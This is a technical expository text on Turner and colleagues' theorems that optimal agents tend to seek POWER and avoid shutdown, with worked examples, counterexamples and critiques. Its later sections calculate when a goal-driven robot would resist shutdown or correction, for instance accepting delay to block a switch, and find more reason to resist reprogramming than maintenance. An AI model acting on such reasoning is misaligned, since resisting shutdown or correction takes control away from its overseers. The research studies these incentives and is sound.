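The corollary is not very surprising. No single resting place is best for most reward functions, and this is as true of the desk as it is of ∅. Under average reward, ending up at ∅ is strictly worse than ending up elsewhere for four goals, strictly better for one and tied for three. The split is the same for the desk, r↘, where ending up is strictly better if the desk is the goal and strictly worse if the goal is r↗, ℓ↙, ℓ↖ or ∅.

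The difference is that the agent can leave the desk. If its goal is the counter, r↗, it can go to the desk first and then move on, and the detour doesn't lower its average reward. So even if the agent shouldn't end up at the desk, it needn't avoid it. Turner and colleagues make this point with a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. The corollary implies that such robots tend not to stay there, but they may well cross the centre on their way elsewhere.

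An agent that enters ∅ can never leave, so it ends up there. If ending up at ∅ is worse than ending up somewhere else, entering ∅ at any time is a mistake. A fairly weak statement about where the agent ends up therefore leads to one about shutdown. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes average reward does at least as well by staying out of ∅. The argument requires only that ∅ is absorbing, so it also applies to any other state without an exit, such as the bottom of the stairwell.

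Turner and colleagues use the video game *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, as an example. They keep the game's movement rules but discard its score, so that the rewards can be anything. In the position they consider, a ghost is immediately to the player's left. If the player goes left, it dies and stays permanently in a "game over" state that shows the final configuration of the maze. If it goes in other directions, it can reach thousands of other RSDs that are unavailable after going left.

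The corollary then implies that average-optimal policies tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions considered look nothing like the real score. If the reward is for being in one particular state, going left can be strictly better only if that state is the final screen reached by going left. The theorem guarantees only that avoiding such a state is optimal for at least half of every orbit, though *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to three quarters in a toy environment.

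This result is about dying immediately by going left. It doesn't show that staying alive indefinitely is optimal for most reward functions. A "game over" state shows the final configuration, so being caught in another corner of the maze leads to a different terminal state, which going left would rule out. For some of the reward functions that make going left suboptimal, the best outcome is a later death somewhere else.

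## Power as the ability to reach many goals

With goal-state indicators, the vote between left and right was a tie because the vote ignores how much better one action is than the other. Turner and colleagues define a second quantity that takes this difference into account, called POWER and written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word.

The definition follows the dispositional view in philosophy, on which power is an ability to bring about outcomes. Money gives people power because it helps with many different goals, while someone in restraints has little power because they can't reach most goals. In an MDP, the value of a state under a reward function R measures how well an agent starting there could pursue R. Averaging this value over many reward functions gives a rough measure of power.

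The plain average has two faults. It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer influence. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state pays 1 per step, the total is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, although the agent's control over its future hasn't changed. Definition 5.2 corrects both:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

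Here V_R(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get from s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the discounted total into a discounted average per step. The earliest remaining reward is one step away and is multiplied by γ, so dividing by γ gives it full weight. If every state gives a reward of 1, POWER is 1 at any γ.

The agent picks the best policy for each reward function separately, and we then average over the reward functions. POWER therefore describes an agent that will know its goal by the time it acts, from the viewpoint of someone who doesn't yet know what that goal will be.

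Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. At ∅ the agent has no choice, so its POWER is ½, the average of one draw. At r↘ it can settle in the better of two states, whose reward averages ⅔. At ℓ↙, POWER is also ⅔ for an agent that cares only about the next step, because it can reach either of two states in one move. POWER at ℓ↙ falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent loses more from being unable to stay at ℓ↖.

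POWER can also rise with γ. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes a game in which the player either takes candy and keeps it for good, or waits and then chooses between chocolate and a hug. At the start, a short-sighted player (γ near 0) compares two next states and has POWER of about ⅔. A patient player (γ near 1) compares three final outcomes and has POWER of about ¾.

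### The special case of a random goal

For goal-state indicator rewards in a deterministic environment, we can work out POWER by counting steps. Let each of the |S| states be the goal with equal probability. If the goal g is d steps away and the agent can stay there, the value of the current state is γᵈ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves γᵈ⁻¹, and the goal has probability 1/|S|. The possible contributions are:

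- a goal d steps away where the agent can stay: γᵈ⁻¹/|S|
- the current state, if the agent can stay there: 1/|S|
- a goal d steps away that the agent can occupy only every other step: γᵈ⁻¹/((1 + γ)|S|)
- a goal d steps away that the agent can pass through only once: (1 − γ)γᵈ⁻¹/|S|
- a goal the agent can't reach: 0

The sum is the share of future time, weighted by the discount rate and counted from the next step, that the agent can expect to spend at a randomly chosen goal. It is at most 1, and it equals 1 if the agent can reach every state in one step and stay there.

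In the eight-state environment this gives the following values. (From ℓ◁, as from r▷, the agent can go directly to either of the two inner states.)

| State | POWER for a random goal | γ = 0.5 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| ℓ↙ | (1 + 1/(1 + γ))/8 | 0.208 | 0.188 |
| r↘ | 2/8 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| ★ | (3 + γ + γ/(1 + γ))/8 | 0.479 | 0.563 |

An agent at ∅ can be at its goal only if the goal is ∅. From r↘, the agent can reach and stay at either of two possible goals. From ℓ↙, it can stay at one possible goal but can be at the other only about half the time. The entry states r▷ and ℓ◁ have the same POWER as r↘ and ℓ↙, respectively.

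Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. By this definition, going right from ★ seeks more POWER than going left, and going left seeks more than shutting down. Yet all three moves reduce the agent's POWER, since ★ has more than any state they lead to. So an action can be "power-seeking" in this theory even when it reduces the agent's power, if another action would have reduced it more.

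Optimal agents do not seek POWER at every step. Turner compares them with consumers, who earn money in order to spend it. If a robot's goal is in a room it can never leave, the robot may keep its options open at a fork until it has to choose, and then enter that room.

Distance to the goal matters less to a patient agent, one whose discount factor γ is close to 1. Suppose a robot on a three-by-three grid can stay on its square or move to an adjacent one, but not diagonally. If every square is equally likely to be the goal, the robot's POWER is (5 + 4γ)/9 in the centre and (3 + 3γ + 2γ² + γ³)/9 in a corner. At γ = 0.5, these are 0.78 and 0.57. At γ = 0.99, they are 0.996 and 0.989.

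More generally, Proposition 5.5 in the paper shows that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. So for a very patient agent, one step can change POWER a lot only if the agent can't reliably undo it in the next step, and switching off is the clearest example.

### More options usually mean more POWER

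The table depends on a particular distribution over goals. If we knew that the goal was ∅, ∅ would have the highest possible POWER. To get a result that doesn't depend on one distribution, Turner and colleagues compare states within each orbit as before, but now count the distributions under which each state has more POWER. The distributions must be over bounded rewards so that the averages exist.

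Proposition 6.6 compares two states, s and s′. Some visit distributions from s′ are strictly best for at least one reward function. If a single swap of states turns all of these into visit distributions available from s, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward distributions, at every γ from 0 to 1. If s also offers a strictly best visit distribution that is not one of these swapped copies, then it is false that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most reward distributions, at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

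The same swap of left and right applies with r↘ as s and ℓ↙ as s′. From r↘, the agent can match anything it can do from ℓ↙, and it can also move to r↗ and stay there. Thus r↘ has more POWER for most distributions. Swapping ∅ with either state shows that ∅ has less POWER than each of them for most distributions.

POWER depends only on what the agent can do from the state in question, so a third option cannot affect the comparison. The proposition therefore has no condition on where other actions lead, unlike the theorems about optimal actions.

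As with actions, an extra step can still prevent an exact match, so the proposition doesn't cover r▷ and ∅. Proposition 6.12 avoids this problem at γ = 1, where only recurrent state distributions (RSDs) matter. If the RSDs available from s include a copy of every RSD from s′ that is strictly best for some reward function, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions over reward functions. If s also has another such RSD, the reverse claim fails. An agent at r▷ can settle in either of two states and an agent at ∅ in only one, so r▷ ranks above ∅.

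This result also extends below γ = 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one state has strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 under some distribution, it also has more at every γ close enough to 1. How close γ must be may depend on the distribution.

For a uniformly random goal, the inequalities in the table hold without the qualifier "most", because the orbit has only one member, as it does for independent draws from a single distribution.

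One limitation of POWER is that it includes options the agent might never discover. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with an enormous number of actions. At one state, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. A second state leads to three final states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and all the other actions lead to the third. The second state has more POWER for most distributions. But an agent that explores by trying random actions will almost certainly never find the two final states that are hard to reach, so in practice it has more choice at the first state.

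They therefore also define a version of POWER based on the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, this POWER at the start is ½ if the agent acts at random, ¾ if it knows how to reach three of the five final states, and ⅚ if it knows how to reach all five. The agent gains power by learning, without any change in its surroundings.

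### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimal agents don't always tend to seek POWER, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent can start by going north or northeast. With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, north leads to a state with POWER ¾ and northeast leads to one with POWER ⅔. But north is optimal with probability only ⅓, compared with ⅔ for northeast.

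A robot in a small building reproduces these numbers. If the robot goes north, it reaches a landing, where it can stay for any length of time and from which it can go on to a hallway. If it goes northeast, it reaches the hallway directly. It can't stay in the hallway, but it can go from there into the kitchen or the office, and it then remains in that room permanently.

From the landing, a patient robot can end up in any of three places, and the best of three uniform draws averages ¾. From the hallway it can end up in either of two, so the average is ⅔. But the robot should go north only if the landing is the best of the three places, which has probability ⅓. Otherwise it should end up in the kitchen or the office, and going through the landing gets it there one step later.

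The same happens with a random goal. The landing has POWER (2 + γ)/5 and the hallway 2/5, so going north seeks more POWER at every γ above 0. Yet north is strictly better for only one of the five goals, the landing itself. Northeast is strictly better for three: the hallway, the kitchen and the office. (If the goal is the starting point, the two tie.)

POWER and the vote over goals give different results because they weigh gains differently. A robot whose goal is the landing loses everything by going northeast, while one whose goal is the kitchen loses only one step by going north. POWER is an average, so one large loss can outweigh several tiny ones. The vote counts each goal once, however small the difference. Turner and colleagues compare POWER to a mean and the probability of being optimal to a median.

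Under average reward, the one-step delay does not reduce the agent's return, so going north is optimal for every reward function in this building and the conflict disappears.

The two criteria also agree when two actions lead to sets of RSDs that don't overlap and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues show that the action leading to the larger set tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal under average reward. In the building, the sets overlap because the robot can reach the kitchen and the office either way.

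Turner's example of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has no such overlap. He replaces winning and losing with random rewards for the final boards, and considers a position where five moves end the game immediately and a sixth leaves five other final boards reachable. For a patient player, the sixth move has a 50% chance of being optimal, and each of the others has a 10% chance. The sixth move also leads to more POWER, ⅚ compared with ½ for each of the others.

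### Empowerment, and the people who are not in the definition

Empowerment, a measure from information theory, predates POWER. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what the agent will observe n steps later. In a deterministic environment where the agent observes its state, this is the logarithm of the number of states it can reach in exactly n steps.

The choice of n, the number of steps, is a problem because empowerment may not converge as n grows. For example, a robot might have to return to a junction after each visit to one of two rooms. Starting from the junction, it could be in either room after an odd number of steps, but only at the junction after an even number. Its empowerment at the junction is therefore 1 bit when n is odd and 0 bits when n is even. Turner and colleagues make this objection with a similar example.

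They also object that empowerment at a single moment can miss control over a whole path. In the eight-state environment, an agent that starts at ℓ↙ can be in either of two states after any number of steps n, and so can one that starts at r↘. Both therefore have an empowerment of 1 bit for every n, although only the agent that starts at r↘ can stay in whichever state it prefers.

Turner and colleagues grant that one could repair empowerment by considering whole paths instead of single moments. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner claims only that POWER "seems better". That seems fair for questions about rewards in an MDP, but POWER, unlike empowerment, requires someone to choose a distribution over reward functions.

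POWER is one agent's ability to achieve goals in one environment. Neither measure covers power over other people, and the definition of POWER includes no second agent who could lose control. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, criticized this in a review of Turner's post. He argued that because the state of an MDP is a single undivided object, it is hard even to say which parts of the world an agent controls or when two agents are competing for the same resources. Turner agreed.

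Studying an agent's effects on people also requires measuring the people's power. Turner and colleagues cite work on games with one human and one artificial player, in which an agent that minimizes the human's empowerment behaves like an adversary and one that maximizes it behaves helpfully. They say they don't yet formally understand whether or when agents that seek POWER disempower others.

An agent's POWER can rise without anyone losing control. If someone opens a second door to the kitchen, the coffee robot's POWER may go up, and people can use the door too. If the robot instead locked everyone else out of the kitchen without changing where it could go itself, its POWER would stay the same.

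## What the environment must look like

The single-goal argument works in almost any environment, as long as the agent has some chance of reaching its goal, one of its actions is certain to lead to the off state ∅, and being off earns no reward. The counting theorems hold in far fewer environments, because the swap in their proofs works only if two parts of the environment match.

### An exact copy

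Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13 both require one set of options to contain a copy of another. An option is a list of numbers with one entry per state, such as the long-run share of time the agent spends in that state. Two sets of options count as copies, or "similar", if some permutation of the states turns one into the other. A permutation moves entries between states without changing their values, so the values must match exactly.

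An agent that stays at ∅ spends all its time in one state, and so does a robot that stays at the desk. Now suppose that at each step at the desk there is a 1% chance that someone knocks the robot into the hall, from which it returns on the next step. It then spends about 99% of its time at the desk and 1% in the hall. No permutation turns (1, 0) into (0.99, 0.01), so the desk is no longer a copy of ∅ and can't serve as the alternative in the corollary about shutdown.

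The first version of the paper with the central theorems, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), avoided this problem by assuming that every action has only one possible outcome. The final version allows random outcomes, and Turner and colleagues list irregular randomness among the limits of their results.

Randomness is less of a problem when it is uniform. If every move in the eight-state environment had a 5% chance of failing and leaving the agent where it was, swapping left and right would still work, because moves would fail equally often on both sides. But if moves within the right region failed only 4% of the time, the discounted visit distributions would no longer match and Proposition 6.9 wouldn't apply, even though moving around on the right would be easier.

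A critic pointed out in an online discussion of the theorems that the Pac-Man example depends on ghosts that move predictably. Suppose one ghost moves at random and its position is part of the final screen. Dying immediately leads to one particular screen for certain, but a player who survives the next step may be unable to guarantee any particular final screen, which would leave no guaranteed outcome to swap with immediate death.

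It isn't only the proof that can fail here. Suppose an agent can shut down or keep running, and that if it keeps running, a coin toss puts it permanently in state a or state b. Every state has a reward of 1 except one bad state, which has 0. Under average reward, the four possible positions of the bad state give these results:

- at the start: a tie
- at ∅: running is better, 1 against 0
- at a or at b: shutdown is better, 1 against ½

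Shutdown is therefore optimal for twice as many reward functions as running is. With goal-state indicators in the same environment, the ratio reverses, because an even chance of reaching the goal is better than none. The single-goal argument requires only a chance of reaching the goal, whereas a general reward function can make a gamble worse than a certain, moderately good outcome.

### Options that share states

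Even an exact copy isn't enough if a third option uses the same states. For example, a robot at its charging dock can stay there, switch off and remain at ∅, or step into a doorway from which it must return on the next step. Staying at the dock is a copy of staying at ∅, but this doesn't guarantee that the two tie overall, because the doorway option also uses the dock state.

The rewards 3, 2 and 0 can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and in each case the robot maximizes its average reward. If it alternates between the dock and the doorway, its average reward is the mean of the rewards for those two states.

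| Reward at ∅, dock, doorway | Switching off | Staying at the dock | Shuttling | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 3, 0, 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | off |
| 2, 3, 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | dock |
| 0, 3, 2 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | dock |
| 2, 0, 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | off |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | shuttling |

Switching off is best three times and staying at the dock only twice. The last two rows, which differ by a swap of ∅ and the dock, show why. The swap raises the reward for staying at the dock, but it also raises the reward for shuttling, which includes the dock. Shuttling is then the best option.

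Theorem 6.13 rules this out by requiring that the states being compared not be involved in any other option that is strictly best for some reward function. The remedy is to put the overlapping options on the same side, as the corollary about shutdown always does by comparing switching off with everything else the robot can do. Under that comparison, the count in this orbit is three to three, as the theorem allows. With goal-state indicators, it is two to one in favour of staying on.

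Proposition 6.9 has a related difficulty with actions the agent can take back. Suppose a robot in a hall can go into a cupboard and return, or go into a kitchen, from which it can only go on to a garden. It can stay in any of these places. From the cupboard all four places remain within reach, while from the kitchen only two do. Yet with discounting, the kitchen is the better move if the goal is the kitchen or the garden, and the cupboard is the better move only if the goal is the cupboard. (If the goal is the hall, the robot should stay put.)

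An example with this structure came up in 2021, after a newsletter summary described the result as a tendency to take the action that leads to more options. Its writer added the condition that the two actions must lead to separate parts of the environment. The theorem itself didn't need to change. A policy picks one action per state, so a robot whose policy is to enter the cupboard from the hall will do so every time it returns to the hall. It can stay in the cupboard or go back and forth, but it never reaches the kitchen, so the paper doesn't count the kitchen among the options it has after entering the cupboard.

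For a single goal, it doesn't matter how many routes overlap by sharing states, because the robot needs only one route to the goal.

### How patient the agent must be

The general result about shutdown assumes the agent maximizes average reward. It fails in the following environment for an agent that discounts future reward. From the start, the agent either shuts down or enters a corridor, m. From the corridor, it enters room a or room b and stays there permanently. We can assign the rewards 1, 0.99, −100, −1,000 and −10,000 to the five states, one to each, in 120 ways.

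The reward at the start is the same whatever the agent does. After removing it and rescaling, shutdown is better exactly when

R(∅) > (1 − γ) × R(m) + γ × the higher of R(a) and R(b).

With γ = 0.1, the corridor has a weight of 0.9 and the better room a weight of 0.1. If the rooms had no weight, the agent would compare only ∅ with the corridor, and each would win 60 times. This agrees with Turner's observation that an agent with γ near 0 is greedy and shows no general tendency either way.

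The rooms change the result in the six arrangements where ∅ has reward 0.99 and the corridor has 1, which leaves only large penalties for the rooms. Entering the corridor gains the agent 0.01 at first, but it then incurs a penalty of at least 100 on every later step. Shutdown is therefore better in these six as well, which makes the count 66 to 54 in its favor.

| Discount rate | Shutdown better | Running better |
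|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | 66 | 54 |
| γ = 0.5 | 70 | 50 |
| γ = 0.9 | 58 | 62 |
| γ = 0.99 | 52 | 68 |
| average reward | 40 | 80 |

So a moderately patient agent favours shutdown even more often than a very impatient one, and running becomes the more common choice only at about γ = 0.9. Under average reward, the corridor no longer matters because the agent compares one resting place with the better of two others, and it favours running two thirds of the time. For these rewards, the discounted count reaches that split, 80 to 40, only when γ is above about 0.999999.

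Assuming γ = 0.99, say, doesn't fix this. If we spread the rewards further apart, to 1, 0.99, −1,000, −1 million and −1 billion, shutdown wins by 70 to 50 at that discount rate too. A wide enough spread has the same effect for any γ below 1. Turner explains why no single value is high enough. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 − ε per step now or 1 per step after a short wait. It takes the smaller reward whenever ε is less than 1 − γ, so at every γ, a more patient agent would choose a different plan for some reward functions.

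Turner proved that, for any one reward function, the ranking of two plans can reverse at most 2|S| − 2 times as γ rises, where |S| is the number of states, so the reversals eventually stop. With five states, there can be at most eight.

An earlier draft of the 2021 paper stated the shutdown result for policies that stay optimal as γ approaches 1, but the final text limited it to average reward. Turner thought the stronger statement was also true and needed only a little more work, but it is false as a claim about every orbit. Suppose a second corridor state follows the first, and every state has a reward of 0 except for one bad state with −1. If ∅ is the bad state, the agent should keep running. If either corridor state is bad, it should shut down, because it can't reach the rooms without incurring the penalty. For the other three positions of the bad state, both choices are equally good.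 So at every γ below 1, shutting down is the better choice for two positions and continuing is better for only one.

Under average reward, a one-time penalty doesn't affect the average, and running scores one while the alternative scores zero. The example relies on exact ties between rewards, but the paper's definition of "most" includes reward functions with ties.

None of this happens with goal-state indicators. In the five-state environment, running is better for three goals (m, a and b), shutdown is better for one (∅), and the two tie when the goal is the start state. These counts are the same for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. No reward is negative, so the corridor can't contain a penalty unless ∅ is the goal.

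Which state has more POWER can also depend on how patient the agent is, as measured by its discount factor γ. Turner compares a state where the agent must wait one step before choosing among three final states with a state where it can choose between two immediately. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the first state has more POWER only when γ is above ⅔.

### Forks and remaining alternatives

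Under average reward, a move the agent can undo never matters, so the average-reward theorem can strictly favour one action only at an irreversible fork such as shutdown, where one choice rules out ending up somewhere else. Turner conceded in 2019 that a rich environment might contain only one cycle for the agent to end up in, and that his results were ill-suited to that case.

The number of alternatives left at the fork also matters. A critic of the theorems proposed an environment resembling a one-way street. For example, a car on a street with five parking places in a row can stay where it is or drive on to the next place, and the fifth place is a scrapyard that represents shutdown. From the first place, staying is best for one of the five goals and driving on is best for the other four.

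Each move forward reduces the car's POWER, because the car can never go back. For a patient driver with independent uniform rewards, POWER falls from ⅚ in the first place to ½ in the scrapyard. Yet in the first three places, driving on is optimal for most goals, and the critic asked which condition of the theory excluded this. Turner answered that for most goals the car still ends up somewhere other than the scrapyard. That is true at the start of the street, by four goals to one. At the fourth place only the scrapyard lies ahead, and staying and driving on are optimal for equally many goals.

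I think both are right because they were discussing different claims. The theorem about where agents end up holds on this street, but the general slogan that optimal agents seek POWER doesn't.

If every policy eventually leads to ∅, the average-reward theorem can't distinguish between policies. Suppose the coffee robot's battery lasts 1,000 steps and nobody can replace it. Whatever the robot does, it runs for a finite time and then stays off forever, so all its policies have the same average reward under every reward function. The discounted argument for a single goal still applies. With γ = 0.99 and the desk three steps away, driving to the desk and staying there until the battery dies is worth about 97, while shutting down now is worth 0. Because machines wear out, this argument is more relevant to them than the more general theorem.

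### States the agent can count and see

The theorems assume a finite number of states. If an agent's actions have fixed outcomes, it must then eventually revisit a state, and after that it repeats the same cycle forever. With infinitely many states, an agent may not "end up" anywhere. For example, it could walk down an endless corridor without spending a positive share of its time in any one place.

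Counting goals also becomes ambiguous when there are infinitely many states. Suppose going left gives access to rooms 2, 4, 6 and so on without end, and going right gives access to rooms 1, 3, 5 and so on. If we pair 2 with 1, 4 with 3 and so on, the two sides are equal. If we pair 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and so on, the right has one room left over. If we pair 4 with 1, 6 with 3 and so on, the left has one left over. With a finite number of rooms, all pairings would agree. For a single given goal, we don't need to compare the two sides, and a route of finite length is enough even if there are infinitely many states.

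The theorems also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks don't meet this condition. Suppose the coffee robot can't tell two hallways apart. In one, the left door leads to the desk and the right door to a shredder. In the other, the doors are reversed. No action is certain to lead to shutdown, so the single-goal argument doesn't apply, and either door may be a sensible choice.

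The argument does apply if the same action leads to shutdown in both hallways and the robot can remember its past actions. Even if it can't see where it is, it can then follow a fixed sequence of actions that has some chance of reaching the desk, which is better than shutting down and having no chance.

The counting theorems are harder to repair. A standard approach treats the robot's beliefs as states, so that "50% in the first hallway, 50% in the second" becomes a single state. But the expected reward in that belief state must be the average of the rewards in the two hallways. Permuting rewards among belief states would usually break this rule and produce a reward function that doesn't correspond to any goal about the hallways. There are also usually infinitely many belief states.

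### What the reward depends on

In these theorems, reward depends only on the current state. A designer might care instead about the whole sequence of events, which can change the count greatly. For example, a robot might first choose whether to switch off or stay on. If it stays on, it then chooses between a red room and a blue room at each of the next nine steps. If it switches off, it sees only darkness for those nine steps.

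When reward depends on the state and the future is unlimited, the robot compares shutdown (∅) with the better of two rooms. If all rewards differ, shutdown is best in a third of the ways to assign them to the states.

Now suppose we score each complete record of what the robot sees. Staying on for nine further steps can produce 2⁹ = 512 records, and switching off can produce only one. If the scores all differ and we assign them to the records in every possible order, each record gets the top score equally often, so shutdown is best in 1 case out of 513. With 19 further steps, it is best in 1 case out of 524,289.

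Suppose instead that a record contains the robot's actions as well as what it sees. Formally, a policy picks an action in every state, including ∅, even though actions there have no effect. If the robot has two actions at each step, there are 512 records with shutdown and 512 without. Each choice is best half the time, so the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears.

The robot and its surroundings are the same in all three cases, but we treat different sets of goals as interchangeable in each. The last count gives equal weight to odd goals such as "be off while selecting the first action nine times in a row". If we leave out the actions of a robot that is off, the count returns to 1 in 513. The result therefore depends partly on whether we include those actions.

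For a single goal, shutdown is a mistake if the agent can't satisfy the goal while it is off. This is the case when the goal is a record in which the robot sees the red room at all nine steps. Being off does no harm if the score depends only on the actions the agent selects.

### How the assumptions changed

The 2019 version made stronger assumptions than the 2021 theorems. Turner assumed that outcomes were fixed and that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same continuous distribution between 0 and 1. His results linking POWER to optimal behaviour covered only the limits where γ approaches 0 or 1, and his strongest results required every plan that could be strictly best to end in a 1-cycle.

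The choice of reward distribution could change how likely each plan is to be optimal. In one of Turner's examples, the agent has three plans. If each reward is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, the first plan is optimal with probability 10/24 and the others with probability 7/24 each. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the first plan is optimal with probability (3 − γ)/6, so its advantage over the others shrinks as the agent becomes more patient and disappears as γ approaches 1.

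Turner spent half a year looking for a version that worked for any distribution. The solution was to reuse the swap of states from his earlier proofs and count over orbits, which made the assumption about independent draws unnecessary.

The claims became more cautious as the mathematics became more general. In 2019 Turner wrote that the sceptics' positions "are contradicted by reasonable interpretations of our theorems". The paper's second version stated as a theorem that farsighted agents usually acquire resources, but by 2021 this was a conjecture. The final paper says outright that it doesn't prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

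Some readers thought this was still not cautious enough. The critic who proposed the one-way street had spent more than 40 hours on the paper and its earlier versions, and counted about 19 non-trivial definitions. His main complaint was that the paper lacks a simple statement of which environments the theorems cover, or why those are the important ones. Turner agreed that the first point needed a better explanation and offered a rule for average reward, which is to look for two actions that lead to separate sets of cycles, where one set contains a copy of the other. Applying this rule to a realistic environment requires knowing every pattern of behaviour the agent could settle into.

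The discussion also led Turner to correct a related claim about simple reward functions. He had considered a probability distribution that halves a reward function's weight for each additional bit in its program. If we add instructions for the swap to a program for a reward function that favours the side with fewer options, we get a program for one that favours the larger side. If those instructions take 15 bits, the functions favouring the larger side have at least 1/32,768 of the weight of the others. Turner had originally claimed that such a bound holds with the same constant in every environment. But the instructions must describe the environment, so the bound becomes weaker as the environment becomes more complex.

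## What it means to model shutdown as an absorbing state

Modeling shutdown as a single absorbing state ∅ assumes that the agent never restarts, that nothing relevant to its reward changes once it is off, and that every way of being off is the same outcome. For a coffee robot, this leaves out that people usually switch it on again later, that the office carries on in the meantime, and that the robot may be off at the desk with the coffee delivered or in the corridor still holding the cup. We can drop these assumptions one at a time, and each affects the results differently.

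### A robot that someone switches on again

Suppose that at every step someone restarts the robot with probability r, and that it then finds itself in the hall. Let V be the value of being in the hall. The value of being off is no longer zero, because

V(∅) = γ × [r × V + (1 − r) × V(∅)],

which gives

V(∅) = V × γr/(1 − γ + γr).

If the robot has a probability r of being switched back on at each step, shutdown only delays it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and r = 1%, the robot stays off for 100 steps on average, and being off is worth about half as much as being in the hall. Being off is worth 91% as much when r = 10%, and only 9% as much when r = 0.1%.

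This changes how much the robot loses when someone else switches it off, and therefore how hard it should try to prevent that. But it doesn't give the robot a reason to switch itself off in the hall, because its policy would switch it off again after every restart and it would never reach the desk.

The condition for accepting k steps of delay to rule out a shutdown risk of p, γᵏ > 1 − p, assumed that the robot loses everything if someone switches it off. If it loses only a share L of its expected reward, prevention pays only if

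γᵏ > 1 − pL.

If someone restarts the robot where it stopped after m steps, L = 1 − γᵐ. With γ = 0.99 and p = 10%, a 20-step pause makes L about 0.18, and the robot accepts a delay of one step instead of 10.

As γ approaches 1, the robot compares k, the number of steps it loses by blocking the switch, with pm, the number it expects to lose by being off. Under average reward, an interruption that is certain to end doesn't lower the robot's average, so the robot has no reason to prevent it. The average-reward corollary no longer covers ∅, since the agent can't stay there forever.

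All this assumes that the robot's objective counts what happens after the restart. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) models shutdown as the end of a run, after which people can choose the next action and start a new run. If the objective covers only the current run, the next run adds nothing to it, so ∅ is absorbing in the calculation.

A restart is also worthless to the coffee robot if people have changed its goal in the meantime, because it will no longer bring coffee. If the robot will be off for 20 steps as before, but there is an even chance that someone reprograms it, L rises from 0.18 to 0.59 and the acceptable delay rises from one step to six. So a robot of this kind has little reason to resist a short break for maintenance and much more reason to resist being corrected, even though both start with the same switch.

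### Coffee that stays delivered

The indicator reward e_g gives the robot reward for being at the desk with the coffee, but the person who ordered the coffee presumably cares about the coffee itself. To model this, we can let each state record whether the robot is on and whether the coffee has arrived, and set the reward to 1 in every step after delivery, whether the robot is on or off.

After delivery, the robot now gets 1/(1 − γ) whether it stays on or shuts down, because the reward continues after shutdown.

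The robot is indifferent to shutdown only as long as the coffee is safe without it. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that somebody takes the cup, unless the robot is guarding it. With γ = 0.99, the delivered coffee is then worth about 50 to a robot that shuts down and 100 to one that stays on guard. The robot again has a reason to keep running, although its reward doesn't depend directly on whether it is running.

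Before delivery, the effect of shutdown depends on whether someone else would do the job. Suppose that when the robot is switched off, a colleague steps in with probability h and takes as long as the robot would have taken. Then L = 1 − h. With γ = 0.99 and a 10% risk of shutdown, the robot would accept 10 steps of delay to protect itself if no colleague would step in. It would accept five steps if the chance of a colleague stepping in is 50%, two if the chance is 80%, and none if it is 90% or more.

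L can even be negative. Suppose a robot has a 95% chance of delivering the coffee in 20 steps, which gives it a value of 0.78, as a fraction of the value of immediate delivery. If a colleague is sure to deliver the coffee in 10 steps, but only when the robot is off, then being off has a value of 0.90, and the robot should switch itself off.

Clark's condition that the goal must require the agent's continued operation is therefore a matter of degree, which L measures. For goals about the world, the single-goal argument shows that shutdown is a mistake only if the agent would achieve a better result than would occur without it. This is a weaker claim than "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", but the condition probably holds for many tasks, since people tend to build machines for jobs that would otherwise go undone or take longer.

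### Goals that several states satisfy

"Coffee delivered" assigns 1 to a whole set of states, so it isn't a goal-state indicator. We can still count over goals of this type by supposing that any set of k of the n states could be the one that satisfies the task. All the reward functions with k ones form a single orbit, and each state, including ∅, belongs to k/n of these sets.

If the set contains ∅, a robot at ★ in the eight-state environment can earn the full reward at every future step by shutting down immediately. No other plan earns more, though one may earn as much, such as going through r▷ to r↘ when both are also in the set. Counting all the sets gives the following results for any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

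| States that satisfy the task | Possible sets | Running strictly better | Shutdown strictly better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | 70 | 35 | 21 | 14 |
| 5 | 56 | 21 | 11 | 24 |
| 6 | 28 | 7 | 2 | 19 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

In every row, running is optimal for more of the reward functions than shutdown is, so "most" of them favour running in the technical sense. But shutdown is optimal more often when more states satisfy the task. When six of the eight states do, immediate shutdown is optimal for 21 of the 28 sets.

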